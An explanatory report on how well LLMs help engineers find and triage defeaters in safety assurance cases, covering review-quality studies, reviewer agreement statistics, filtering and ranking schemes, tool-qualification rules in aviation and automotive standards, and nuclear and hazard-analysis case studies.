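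The estimate uses a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they make another catch and see how many of those fish have tags. If tagged fish make up a fifth of the new catch, they probably make up about a fifth of the lake. In symbols, if *n*₁ fish received tags and *m* of the *n*₂ fish in the later catch have them, then *m*/*n*₂ should be close to *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is the total number of fish. Rearranging this gives the Lincoln–Petersen index:

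*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

Here the two catches are the lists of defeaters from the two models, and *m* is the number of defeaters on both lists. For example, two lists of 40 defeaters with 23 in common would give 40 × 40 / 23, or about 70. Together the lists would contain 57 different defeaters, leaving about 13 unfound. Bloomfield left out defeaters about security and about the assurance case itself. His overall list of 40 gave an estimated total of about 70, and a shorter list of 20 important defeaters, the "fat fish", gave about 30.

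Bloomfield called the calculation speculative and the numbers "not meaningful", and presented them only as a hint of a possible method. The formula assumes that the two catches are independent, but ChatGPT and Gemini were trained on much of the same text and tend to report the same defeaters. This overlap increases *m* and makes the estimate too low. If five of the 23 matches in the example were due to shared training, the corrected total would be 40 × 40 / 18, or about 89. The result also depends on a judgement about whether a specific defeater and its general version count as a match.

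A more serious problem is that capture-recapture assumes a fixed population, such as the fish in a lake, whereas Bloomfield observes that almost anything might be a defeater. The method counts every doubt the models raise, including doubts that no engineer would accept. A team could improve it by counting only accepted findings and by using a model for one review and people for the other, since their blind spots would probably differ more than two models' would. Even then, flaws that are hard for both to see would barely affect the estimate.

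In the same exercise, neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield judged most important, though they did find the general class it belongs to. An engineer who already suspected the problem would probably recognise it in the general warning, but one who didn't might agree with the warning and still miss the specific problem.

### Reviews against written criteria

*LLMs as Judges*, by Yu and colleagues, tested complete reviews rather than lists of defeaters. Each review applied one of the four steps in Kelly's procedure, which range from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it. The study used five published assurance cases of 24 to 76 elements each. One served as a worked example, and the models reviewed the other four.

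Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with three prompts. The plain prompt supplied the case and a description of the review criterion. A longer one added step-by-step instructions for identifying each issue, describing it and suggesting a remedy, and the longest also included the worked example with a human review. Running each combination of four cases, four criteria, four models and three prompts five times produced 960 reviews.

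Two assessors used a sample to agree on rating guidelines, and one of them then rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures. Informativeness is how concretely a review explains its points, coherence is how free it is of hallucinations, and usefulness is how much it would help the person developing the argument. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four criteria. The first three score columns are for the prompt with the worked example, and the last is for the plain prompt.

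| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness | Usefulness, plain prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Every model scored much better for informativeness than for usefulness. This agrees with the results on the 171 defeaters, where about half were concrete but developers confirmed only a quarter. The models were better at producing findings that look like a competent reviewer's than findings a developer needs. The detailed prompt improved usefulness for all four models, so a careless prompt wastes engineers' time. These scores are one co-author's opinion, and that person had not built any of the cases.

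The models did best on checking the form of the argument and worst on checking that it contains enough information. They did poorly on the second check because assurance cases refer to other documents, such as test reports and specifications, which the models had not received, and they often reported these references as problems. A developer who has the test report gains nothing from a complaint that its contents are unclear, but still has to read and reject the complaint.

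LLM reviewers are also less useful for checking form than they seem. One common error in the test cases was giving several elements the same label. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicates but did not always find them all. An ordinary program that compares labels would find every duplicate in a fraction of a second, with no false positives. Any team that already has such a program should use it for this check instead of an LLM.

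The assurance case for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers shows how a small error of this kind can spread. Two of its goals are labeled G3. One says that the system mitigates overinfusion (too much of the drug) and has nothing to support it. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this gap and suggested filling it with test results or a hazard analysis. The other G3 concerns underinfusion and does have supporting evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked support. An engineer who checked only the overinfusion goal would have accepted the whole finding, even though it was wrong about underinfusion.

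Other findings were reasonable questions that nobody could answer from the text. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reported that the case for Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, uses the same operational test logs to support two goals, one about design and one about operation, and that the logs might not be comprehensive enough for both. Someone has to open the logs to find out whether there is a flaw, so most of the work this finding creates comes after the model has finished.

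The models also graded each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). In nine of the 12 comparisons across criteria and prompts, they agreed on individual cases less often than chance would predict, even though their average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. If a manager used such a grade to decide whether a case was ready for the regulator, the decision would depend largely on which model produced the grade.

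Yu and colleagues say that the need to refine and filter the models' reviews by hand could make assurance cases more expensive to develop.

### How far these studies can be trusted

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using LLMs with assurance cases, eight of which described a study of how well the models performed. They concluded that none of these works showed an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain. Their objections concern tests that compare a model's output with existing human work, as CoDefeater and the York study of the nine fragments do.

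They question whether the human answers are worth matching. Some studies faulted a model for not producing the right number of defeaters, but nobody knows what the right number is. Many published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which engineers should already have considered in their hazard analysis. One of the four human defeaters for the beam interlock claim is an example. If a model mostly repeats the hazard analysis, its findings may be correct but save no work.

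Another objection is that the models' training data may have included the answers. The collider case appeared in 2023, and Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo may have been trained on it. They rewrote the fragments in a different format and argued that most of them could not have been in the training data in that form. This is a weak defence, because changing the format does little to hide the content. GPT-4 Turbo's poor ratings are better evidence that it was not reproducing memorised answers, but a later model that had memorised more of the same documents might score higher without being a better reviewer.

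Graydon and Lehman also object that the examples are small and academic, and leave out much of what real safety work involves. This objection applies strongly to the cases in *LLMs as Judges*. For example, a security case for an instant messaging server has goals with no support because the paper presenting it ran out of space. Yu and colleagues count these as errors that a review should catch. A model that reports them is right about the published diagram, but it hasn't found a gap in anyone's safety argument.

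Some of these objections do not apply to the studies by Viger and colleagues of AI-supported eliminative argumentation. Developers and practitioners judged the findings directly, so the model could get credit for raising a new doubt and got none merely for matching an old answer. The two industrial cases, with 317 and 506 nodes, are also much larger than the usual examples. If the eight practitioners were writing new cases, the model had no published answers to reproduce from its training data. The 25% figure is less secure against that concern, because the collider material had been public for more than a year when the 2024 paper appeared.

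The user study had only eight participants, and the talk gives percentages without the number of defeaters, so 32% could be a few dozen findings or several hundred. The practitioners decided for themselves what to add, and the published results do not show whether independent experts would have agreed. People who volunteer to try a new tool may also judge it generously.

Graydon and Lehman also ask what the model should be compared with, a question these results cannot answer. If LLMs are useful because they have learned common patterns of doubt, engineers might do as well with a printed checklist of those patterns. A checklist costs almost nothing to reuse and produces no invented findings to dismiss. But it can't name the affected claim or explain why a doubt matters there, so a model ought to do better at both. A trial could quite easily measure whether that advantage is worth the extra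 reading.

All the models named in these experiments are also old. The newest, GPT-4.1, came out in the spring of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Some of the failures, such as overlooking duplicate labels or confusing two goals called G3, should now be rare. Current models can also read large collections of supporting documents, which would remove many of the complaints about references that the earlier models couldn't open. I expect a current model would have a higher acceptance rate on the same two industrial cases, but 25% is not a reliable basis for estimating how much higher.

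Even a better model will report some unusable findings, because engineers reject some of them based on knowledge they haven't written down. It may also raise subtler doubts, which are more valuable when they are right but take longer to dismiss when they are wrong. Viger's team published all 171 defeaters, its assessment of them, and the software that generated them, which accepts new prompts and assurance cases. Generating a new list with a current model would therefore be easy, but persuading the developers of the two cases to judge it would be harder.

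## How much work is it to check and filter the findings?

Checking one finding can take a minute or several days, depending mostly on whether somebody has already written down the answer. Engineers have accepted only a quarter to a third of the models' findings, so they spend much of this time on findings they reject. The published studies of defeaters include ratings of the findings but not how long people took to read them. However, one finding about the Large Hadron Collider has enough background to show which parts of the check would take time.

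### One finding, step by step

The finding is about the collider's beam loss monitors, which detect particles escaping from the beam. Critical Systems Labs (2023) lists the monitoring system as one of four parts of the machine protection system, with the beam interlock, the dumping system and a system for safe machine parameters. Rohlinger and colleagues reproduce the finding in full. The problem it reports (*what*) is "total reliance" on the monitors to detect intolerable beam loss, and the location (*where*) is "CHILD CLAIM 9". The reason given (*why*) is that the argument assumes the monitors always give timely warnings, so a fault in them could make the protection system fail.

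The engineer first has to work out what the doubt is, because the wording covers at least two. The monitors might stop working, or they might respond too slowly. Spare monitors would help if one failed, but they wouldn't fix a slow design, and checking for that requires timing measurements. A safety engineer can separate these doubts without knowing anything about particle accelerators, and should, because one may be justified even if the other isn't.

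Then the engineer has to find the claim, identified only as "CHILD CLAIM 9", among the case's 506 nodes. Software can look it up if the label matches the one in the case, but a person still has to read the claims around it to see how much it matters. A claim that the monitors detect beam loss in time matters far more if the claim above it depends on those monitors alone for detection.

Checking the system documents is the hardest part here. The finding claims "total" reliance on the monitors, but according to the 2026 article on the case, other connected systems can trigger a beam dump before the monitors detect anything. That answers the finding as worded. The collider would still rely totally on the monitors for any dangerous kind of beam loss that no other system would notice in time. Working out whether such a kind exists requires a domain expert, probably someone at CERN who knows how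 beams fail.

The hardware description at least partly contradicts the reading that this finding flags "a single point of failure" that needs reliability evidence. Rohlinger and colleagues describe the finding that way, and most people would read it the same way. Because it sounds right, people can easily skip this check.

The engineer also has to check whether each finding duplicates one of the 105 defeaters already in the case or another finding on the model's list. Comparing the wording isn't enough, because a model might describe two different doubts, such as a dead monitor and a slow one, in nearly the same words. Sorting the doubts by type narrows the search. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) offer seven categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, including logical fallacies, problems with the operating context and doubts about the validity of evidence,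 but they acknowledge that the categories overlap. The monitor finding could go under physical faults or monitoring failures, so the engineer would have to look in both.

The team then decides how to handle each doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes this step in Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases that heavily emphasizes investigating doubts. The team either dismisses a doubt as unwarranted or refines it into a specific defeater and investigates it. The investigation gets its own small argument, which either sustains or refutes the defeater.

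Until then, the Assurance 2.0 software treats the challenged claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. It also assumes that each defeater, if true, damages the node it points to. If a team pasted a model's raw list into the case, the case would be incomplete until the team had dealt with every item, including the irrelevant ones. The team therefore has to do most of the triage before adding anything to the case.

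One way to refute a defeater is to attach another defeater to it. In this example, the engineer could challenge the word "total" by pointing to the other systems that can trigger a dump. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against merely negating the doubt, since "the monitors are not a weakness" only restates the original claim. A proper rejection needs its own reason, and working that out can take as long as confirming a good finding.

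The engineer should then record the reason, perhaps in two sentences with a reference to the interlock's documentation. This is quick while the answer is fresh. Without a record, the model may well produce the same finding in the next review, and somebody will have to work out the answer again.

A team that keeps the finding has to resolve it. The quickest repair would be a link from the claim about the monitors to the part of the case about the interlock, which a safety engineer could add in minutes. A reliability analysis of the monitors would take much longer, and changing the machine would take longer still. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the team can also accept the flaw as a residual risk if it judges the risk insignificant. That judgement requires a domain expert and someone with the authority to accept the risk.

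A safety engineer can do most of the reading, searching and recording alone, but the domain expert's time is often scarcer. A team could save some of that time by collecting questions for one session with the expert. Clarifying the wording first would also help, so that the expert gets a precise question about undetected beam losses instead of a general worry about the monitors.

### Experts score the same finding differently

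How much work triage takes depends partly on whether one person's judgement is enough. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed two human reviewers' scores for the 171 findings, and the reviewers often disagreed. They gave the same score (0, 1 or 2) to the *why* of 42 of the 75 cruise control findings.

That is 56%, which sounds fairly good until one asks how often they would have agreed by chance. One reviewer gave a 2 to 55 of the 75 findings and the other gave a 2 to 50. Two people who hand out that many 2s will often match even if they score at random. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

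*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The chance that both reviewers give a 2 is 55/75 × 50/75, or about 0.49. The chance that both give a 1 is 19/75 × 24/75, or about 0.08, and the chance that both give a 0 is close to zero, so the expected agreement is about 0.57. The observed agreement was 0.56, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. The reviewers agreed slightly less often than they would be expected to if each had given every score just as often but at random.

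The table gives kappa for all three parts of the findings.

| Part of the finding | Cruise control (75 findings) | Collider (97 findings) |
|---|---:|---:|
| *What* the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| *Where* it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| *Why* it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed most on *where*, which is close to a factual question because a finding either identifies a claim or doesn't. They agreed least on *why*, which should help an engineer decide whether the finding deserves work. They gave only 71 findings matching scores on both *what* and *why*.

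These values may be low partly because most scores were the same, which raises the expected agreement and tends to lower kappa. Almost all the disagreements about *why* were between a 1 and a 2, so they concerned whether a reason was generic or specific, not whether the finding gave one. The scores also measure how informative a finding is, and engineers might agree more or less often on whether to keep it.

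The counts also don't add up. Viger counted 171 findings, and Rohlinger and colleagues repeat that figure, but 75 and 97 make 172. The data seem to have 172 rows, because each reviewer's *why* scores add up to 75 and 97, and the paper's total of 688 scores is 172 findings × 2 reviewers × 2 parts. One row may be a duplicate, or somebody may have split a finding in two. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but one row is too few to affect the results.

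The disagreement adds work to triage because a single reader's decisions depend partly on who that reader is. A team that wants consistent decisions needs a second reader, and the two must discuss each finding they disagree on. Suppose a model reports 100 findings and the readers disagree on 40, which is about how often the reviewers disagreed on *why*. Two people reading every finding do 200 readings. If a discussion takes each of them half as long as a reading, the 40 discussions add the equivalent of 40 more readings. The total is 240, or 2.4 times the work of a single reader.

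A team can avoid much of this work by having a second person check only the rejections that would be dangerous if they were wrong. Accepted findings get another look anyway when somebody tries to repair the flaw, but rejected ones usually aren't looked at again. Somebody still has to judge which rejections would be dangerous, but that is quicker than judging whether each finding is right.

### A long list can hide the serious findings

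Graydon and Lehman ask how much value identifying defeaters adds to safety work, and at what cost. The value probably comes from a few findings, but a model writes all of its findings in the same confident style.

Bloomfield calls this problem "swamping". One easy way to produce defeaters is to negate the clauses of a standard. If a standard requires tests to cover hardware failures, the defeater is that the tests may not cover them. A model can do this for every clause in seconds. Each result is relevant and grammatical, and might be true. But the list includes no judgement about which problems are likely on this particular project, and Bloomfield considers that judgement essential.

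Checking the findings takes attention as well as hours. In Bloomfield's experience, working through generated defeaters is somewhat addictive and can displace actual thinking. An engineer can spend a morning rejecting plausible doubts, and produce a long record of doing so, without asking what could really go wrong.

So a shorter list could improve the review even if it saved no time, as long as the serious findings stayed on it. Bloomfield's concern is an expert's impression from the small exercise with ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody has measured how often engineers overlook a serious finding because it is surrounded by others. Researchers could easily test this by planting a known flaw in a short list for some reviewers and a long list for others.

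### Filtering, recording and ranking

Rohlinger and colleagues propose filtering the list automatically. They trained their classifiers mainly on findings where the two reviewers had agreed, then tested them on the disputed ones. The headline result is an average F1-score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 1. Rohlinger and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each possible score (0, 1 and 2), then averaged the results, giving more weight to the scores that occurred more often.

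The detailed results don't support letting the program take over much of the sorting, despite its F1 of 0.84. For the *why* of the cruise control findings, the program was right 92% of the time overall, but it matched one reviewer only 50% of the time and the other 56%. The overall figure can be that high only if a prediction counts as right when it matches either reviewer. A program that always answered 2 would then be right on every finding that one reviewer scored 1 and the other scored 2. Against each reviewer separately, the best overall version of the program had F1-scores between 0.43 and 0.69.

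On the disputed findings, the program gave full marks, a 2, in 169 of its 184 scores for *what* and *why*, or 92%. The human reviewers gave 2s in 55% and 68% of theirs. Used as a filter, the program would remove very few findings, so it would save engineers almost no reading.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program improved agreement by about 40%, but they measured this on the disputed findings, which they had selected because the two human reviewers disagreed. Almost any third opinion would agree with the reviewers better than they agreed with each other on such findings. On the *why* of the disputed cruise control findings, the reviewers had a kappa of −0.50 with each other, while the program had a kappa of −0.09 with one of them and 0.10 with the other.

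The filter for *where* is stricter and riskier to use. It looks for references to numbered nodes and gives a 0 to findings that describe the location in words. It gave a 0 to 32 of the 92 disputed findings, while the human reviewers gave a 0 to only 12 and 4. If a team discarded everything with a 0 for *where*, it would lose findings that people could locate easily. It might also lose some of the most valuable findings, those about things the case leaves out, because a missing hazard has no node number.

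A better model than BERT could probably do more of this sorting, and current LLMs can read a finding together with the relevant documents. But any filter trained on scores for wording will keep incorrect findings that are well phrased, and it may discard a finding about a real flaw because it is clumsily written.

Gohar and colleagues propose Defeater Cards to avoid triaging the same doubt twice. A card is a form with six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. It records the affected claim, the assumptions behind the doubt, the people or tools that raised the doubt, the conditions that trigger the problem, and any remaining risk. It also has a status, such as open or mitigated. When a review raises an old doubt, an engineer can look up the card instead of repeating the investigation. Gohar and colleagues also suggest that cards could give LLMs the context they need to evaluate a case,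 which might stop a model from reporting doubts the team has already settled.

Cards take time to write, though. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that complete documentation requires significant time and resources, and they leave user studies for future work. A full card makes sense for a serious defeater that the team will have to monitor for years. A one-line reason would be enough for a finding that an engineer rejects in a minute, since filling in the card would take far longer than the triage. Software can fill in some fields, such as the date and identifier, but those take little time to fill in by hand.

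Somebody also has to check the cards. One of the published examples concerns a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. The card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights as violations of a 2-second limit, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within that limit. The affected claim is labeled C3.2 on the card but G1.2 in the accompanying text. An engineer could quickly resolve these small errors in an illustrative example by asking the team, but a reviewer who relied on the card years later might have nobody to ask.

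The main danger with recorded decisions is that a good reason for dismissing a doubt can go out of date. Suppose the team dismisses the monitor finding because other systems would trigger a dump first, and an upgrade later changes one of those systems. The card would still list the doubt as settled, and a model with access to the cards might not raise it again. To prevent this, Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each defeater and the events that should prompt another review. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts to make its case look robust and leaves out the serious ones. A model that produces minor doubts with almost no work from the team would make this easier.

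If a team can't shorten the list, it can at least start with the most important findings. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a way to rank defeaters in safety cases for the most capable AI models. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, followed by doubts that would force the team to restructure the argument or make wide changes to the system. The team then gives each remaining doubt a score:

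score = (*w*ₚ × probability + *w*ᵢ × impact) / (*w*ₑ × effort)

Probability is the team's estimate of how likely the doubt is to be right. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. Effort is a rough estimate of the work needed to settle the doubt. All three run from 0 to 1, and each *w* is a weight the team chooses in advance.

Their example is a claim that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. One reason to doubt this is that new types of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past. Another is that managers may be pressured to keep the system online. With invented values and all weights set to 1, the doubt about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the doubt about pressure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The team should therefore investigate detection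 first, because it has the higher score.

Impact barely affects the formula's result in the example because impact values are so much smaller than the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. They also suggest that teams with few resources might care more about effort, but changing the weight on effort never changes the ranking because it divides every score by the same number.

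For LLM findings, a bigger problem is that quick, likely and trivial doubts rank highest. Suppose an engineer gives the monitor finding a probability of 0.1, an impact of 0.3 and an effort of 0.9. Its score is (0.1 + 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.44. A wrong document number might have a probability of 0.9, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1, and score 9.1. The team would correct the document number first, along with every other small error on the list. The earlier steps would move the monitor finding up only if somebody had already recognised that it might require wide changes.

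Barrett and colleagues say the case remains incomplete until the team has resolved every defeater, however low it ranks, or accepted it as a residual doubt, so the ranking sets only the order of work. But a project with a deadline may stop partway down the list, and the findings at the bottom would tend to be unlikely and slow to settle. In safety work, some of those matter most. Much of the triage also happens before ranking, because nobody can estimate a finding's probability or the effort it needs without reading and understanding it. Ranking can therefore save investigation time but not much reading time.

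### The checking that standards require

Some of the checking is mandatory. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires a team to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's required processes if nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it does what the team relies on it to do. A companion document, DO-330, defines five levels of qualification and the evidence each one requires. The strictest level is for tools that could insert an error into the most critical software, and the lightest is mostly for tools that could fail to detect an error but not insert one.

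Under this rule, an LLM needs no qualification if engineers carry out every required review as before and then look at the model's findings, because the model hasn't replaced any of those reviews. DO-178C also doesn't require an assurance case, so the rule applies only where the model's review replaces one of the standard's own checks, such as a review of software requirements.

Checking becomes harder if the team cuts its own review because the model has already done one. Engineers can verify a finding by triaging it, but it is much harder to verify that the model missed no flaws in the rest of the document. Somebody has to look for those flaws, which means doing the review again. The team must then either give up the saving or qualify the model.

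Qualifying an LLM for this job would be difficult even at the lightest level, which requires the team to state what the tool must do and show that it does it. This is simple for a program that finds duplicate labels, but there is no complete list of argument weaknesses to test an LLM against. The same prompt can also produce a different list each time, and a supplier may replace the model during the project, so the team might have to repeat some of the work.

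ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, leads to a similar result by grading how each tool is used. The team assesses whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected and, if so, how likely somebody is to prevent or catch the malfunction. The answers determine one of three levels of required confidence in the tool, and the lowest level requires no qualification. An LLM that adds findings to a full human review should normally fall into that level, because the human reviewers can still catch what the model misses. If the team removes the human review, it is less likely to catch a missed flaw, and the required level rises.

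ISO 26262 also requires someone with a degree of independence from the authors to review the safety case. The model's list can help that reviewer but doesn't remove the requirement. For both standards, Viger's recommended arrangement is the cheapest to justify: the model supports the engineers' own search for defeaters rather than replacing it. This avoids the cost of qualification but saves little human review time.

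A team can still save time on work that no standard requires, such as informal reviews of early drafts. If the full human review continues, the team can also filter the model's findings as aggressively as it likes, because losing an optional finding leaves the case no worse than it would have been without the model. Developers of frontier AI have more freedom because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, no comparable standard specifies how much safety assurance is enough for them. They have to set their own minimum for the share of checking that people do.

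## What have studies of working time found?

No published study appears to have timed engineers reviewing an assurance case with and without an LLM. The user study of AI-supported eliminative argumentation reports no working times. Yu and colleagues assumed that LLMs should speed up assurance work, then measured the quality of the models' reviews. CoDefeater examined how effectively a model finds defeaters and whether it can come up with new ones.

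The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work. Nuclear engineers have estimated how much time an LLM saves when it drafts safety documents. Hazard analysis researchers have mostly measured whether a model's answers are correct. Software researchers have timed people at work. In one trial, developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster.

### A nuclear safety chapter in half the time

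The most detailed estimate is a time saving of about 50%, from a case study at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to draft one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. Such a document describes a nuclear facility's design, analyses its hazards and possible accidents, and sets out how its operators will manage safety.

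The facility was DOME, a converted reactor containment building where companies will test experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The team assumed that DOME would host a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter was the first in a standard industry outline. It gave a general description of the plant and site and an overview of the safety case.

The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool that divides research, writing and review among several LLM agents. People first had to set up the outline, write a prompt for each part of the chapter, choose the source documents and adjust the settings. Nuclear safety analysts then read the draft and commented on it.

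Some of the draft's content was invented. It gave the reactor a power of 600 megawatts, which is 30 times the maximum that DOME can host. It also included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. Sinha Roy and colleagues suggest that the model had fallen back on general knowledge about reactors, and one analyst guessed the same about the 600-megawatt figure.

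The chapter also described individual systems where the analysts wanted a short overview of how the safety case would be developed, and it mentioned hydrogen production for no clear reason. It contained parts of the prompts and the agents' conversations, along with first-person remarks about the writing. It had few of the numbers, tables and figures that the analysts expected, partly because the tool couldn't read tables or images in the source documents and partly because the hypothetical reactor's design was unfinished.

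Despite all this, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft could save about half the time of writing the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues don't say how many analysts took part, and they report no logged hours for the analysts, the people who set up the tool or anyone writing a chapter manually. They also had no manual version to compare with, because the approved safety analysis for DOME follows an older outline with a very different structure. The analysts therefore had to imagine the manual work to make their estimate.

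The estimate sounds firmer in some parts of the report than in others. The analysts judged that the draft "could result in" the saving, but a later section refers to a "demonstrated ~50 percent reduction" in effort. Elsewhere the saving is given as more than 50% for any of the models considered, or as up to 50% on the laboratory's next project. All of these figures come from the same expert judgement about one chapter.

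The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that a recent study by the same reactor programme had shown AI could cut both document development time and regulatory review cycles by as much as 50%. If this was the DOME study, it offers some support for the claim about development time but none for the claim about review cycles, because no regulator reviewed the chapter.

### What the 50% leaves out

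The analysts' estimate probably excludes the time spent setting up the tool. A separate team did that work, and the analysts did not help write the prompts. Some of the set-up was trial and error. The tool cuts source documents into chunks before searching them, and the team tried chunks from 300 to 2,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so somebody had to read and compare the resulting drafts. With the smallest chunks, the draft covered the reactor building in depth but neglected the other structures. With the largest, it repeated the passage on the reactor building almost word for word.

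Suppose, as an invented example, that a chapter takes 20 person-days to write by hand and 10 when the analysts start from a model's draft. If set-up takes another four days, the total is 14 and the saving falls from 50% to 30%. If the same set-up serves four similar chapters, it adds one day to each and the saving is 45%. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect this kind of reuse, because the tool can save an outline and its prompts as a template.

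Sinha Roy and colleagues also had to use an old model, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, because the government cloud service had not approved anything newer. They gave two later models the same prompt for one part of the chapter and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and the Microsoft tool with GPT-4o averaged 2.5. In one passage, GPT-4o gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500, which both newer models gave correctly. A draft from a current model should need fewer corrections, so the saving in drafting could well exceed 50% by now.

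Even a reliable figure for drafting wouldn't apply to review. The analysts expected to save time because the model had given them a first draft, whereas a reviewer starts with a finished document. The analysts' reading of that draft is the part of the study most like LLM review assistance. They had to notice that 600 megawatts was wrong and decide whether the passage on hydrogen belonged there, much as an engineer has to judge each finding from a model. The published report does not include how long the analysts spent on this.

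A second nuclear project reported an even larger time saving. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an AI tool created a 208-page licensing document in about one day, while the US Department of Energy says a team would typically need four to six weeks. The tool worked from an existing preliminary safety analysis, which it converted into sections equivalent to a licence application, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

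The tool took one day to generate the document, which is not comparable with the weeks a team needs to complete one. An expert who read the result called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. If a team then needed two weeks to check and correct it, the job would take 11 working days instead of 20 to 30. That saving of 45% to 63% would still be large, but much smaller than the comparison of one day with four to six weeks suggests. The tool also did something close to review by listing information that was missing from the application, but the comparison doesn't show how much time that list saved.

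### Hazard analysis with an LLM

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, and its results feed into the assurance case. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. They then ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is given, withheld, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time. Each way a command could be dangerous is called an unsafe control action.

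An LLM can suggest answers for people to judge, which is similar to suggesting defeaters. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tried this by describing a water heater to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, and asking it 78 questions, such as whether switching on the heating element too early could make the water exceed 90°C. The heater came in three versions, and the more complex ones had extra valves and a heat exchanger. Both researchers then classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect, and discussed their differences.

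| Version of the heater | Questions | Words in the answers | Correct and useful | Incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simplest | 6 | 862 | 49% | 11% |
| Intermediate | 28 | 3,436 | 43% | 16% |
| Most complex | 44 | 5,106 | 28% | 36% |

(The paper prints 5,016 words for the most complex version, but its own total of 9,404 requires 5,106, so two digits have probably changed places.)

None of the paper's three research questions is about time, but the word counts give some idea of where the time would go. At 200 words a minute, a person could read all 78 answers in about 47 minutes, so most of the time would go to deciding which sentences are wrong. That gets harder as the system grows. Between the simplest and the most complex version, the amount of text rose sixfold while the useful share fell from about half to little more than a quarter. A current model would probably make far fewer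 mistakes on a water heater, but a test on a water heater can't show whether the same decline would appear on a system as complicated as a particle accelerator.

Other studies of STPA have also concentrated on the quality of the results. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared several ways for people to work with ChatGPT on an automatic emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT alone was inadequate, but careful collaboration could produce better results than experts working alone. The paper lists efficiency among the subjects of its findings, but its conclusion gives no figure in hours.

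Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, present free software that automates parts of STPA. They tested it on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and they claim in the abstract that it is highly accurate and saves engineers "time and effort". The abstract doesn't include a figure for the time saved, and accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a saving. If a model completes 95 of 100 entries correctly but nobody knows which five are wrong, an engineer may have to check all 100.

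In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out a risk assessment unaided, using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, so there was no human working time to compare. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, although ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the prompt better. An engineer would have to find and repair those weaknesses, and the time needed would depend on how easy they were to spot.

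Most of this research consists of case studies on one or two systems, as *SAFARI* (2026) points out. *SAFARI* provides a larger benchmark, based on real hazard analyses from the car industry, in which models identify hazardous events, rate how severe, frequent and controllable they are, and propose safety goals. This is a much better sample than a single system such as a water heater. But the benchmark scores models' answers rather than measuring working time, and the earlier work it builds on had shown only a potential to reduce manual effort.

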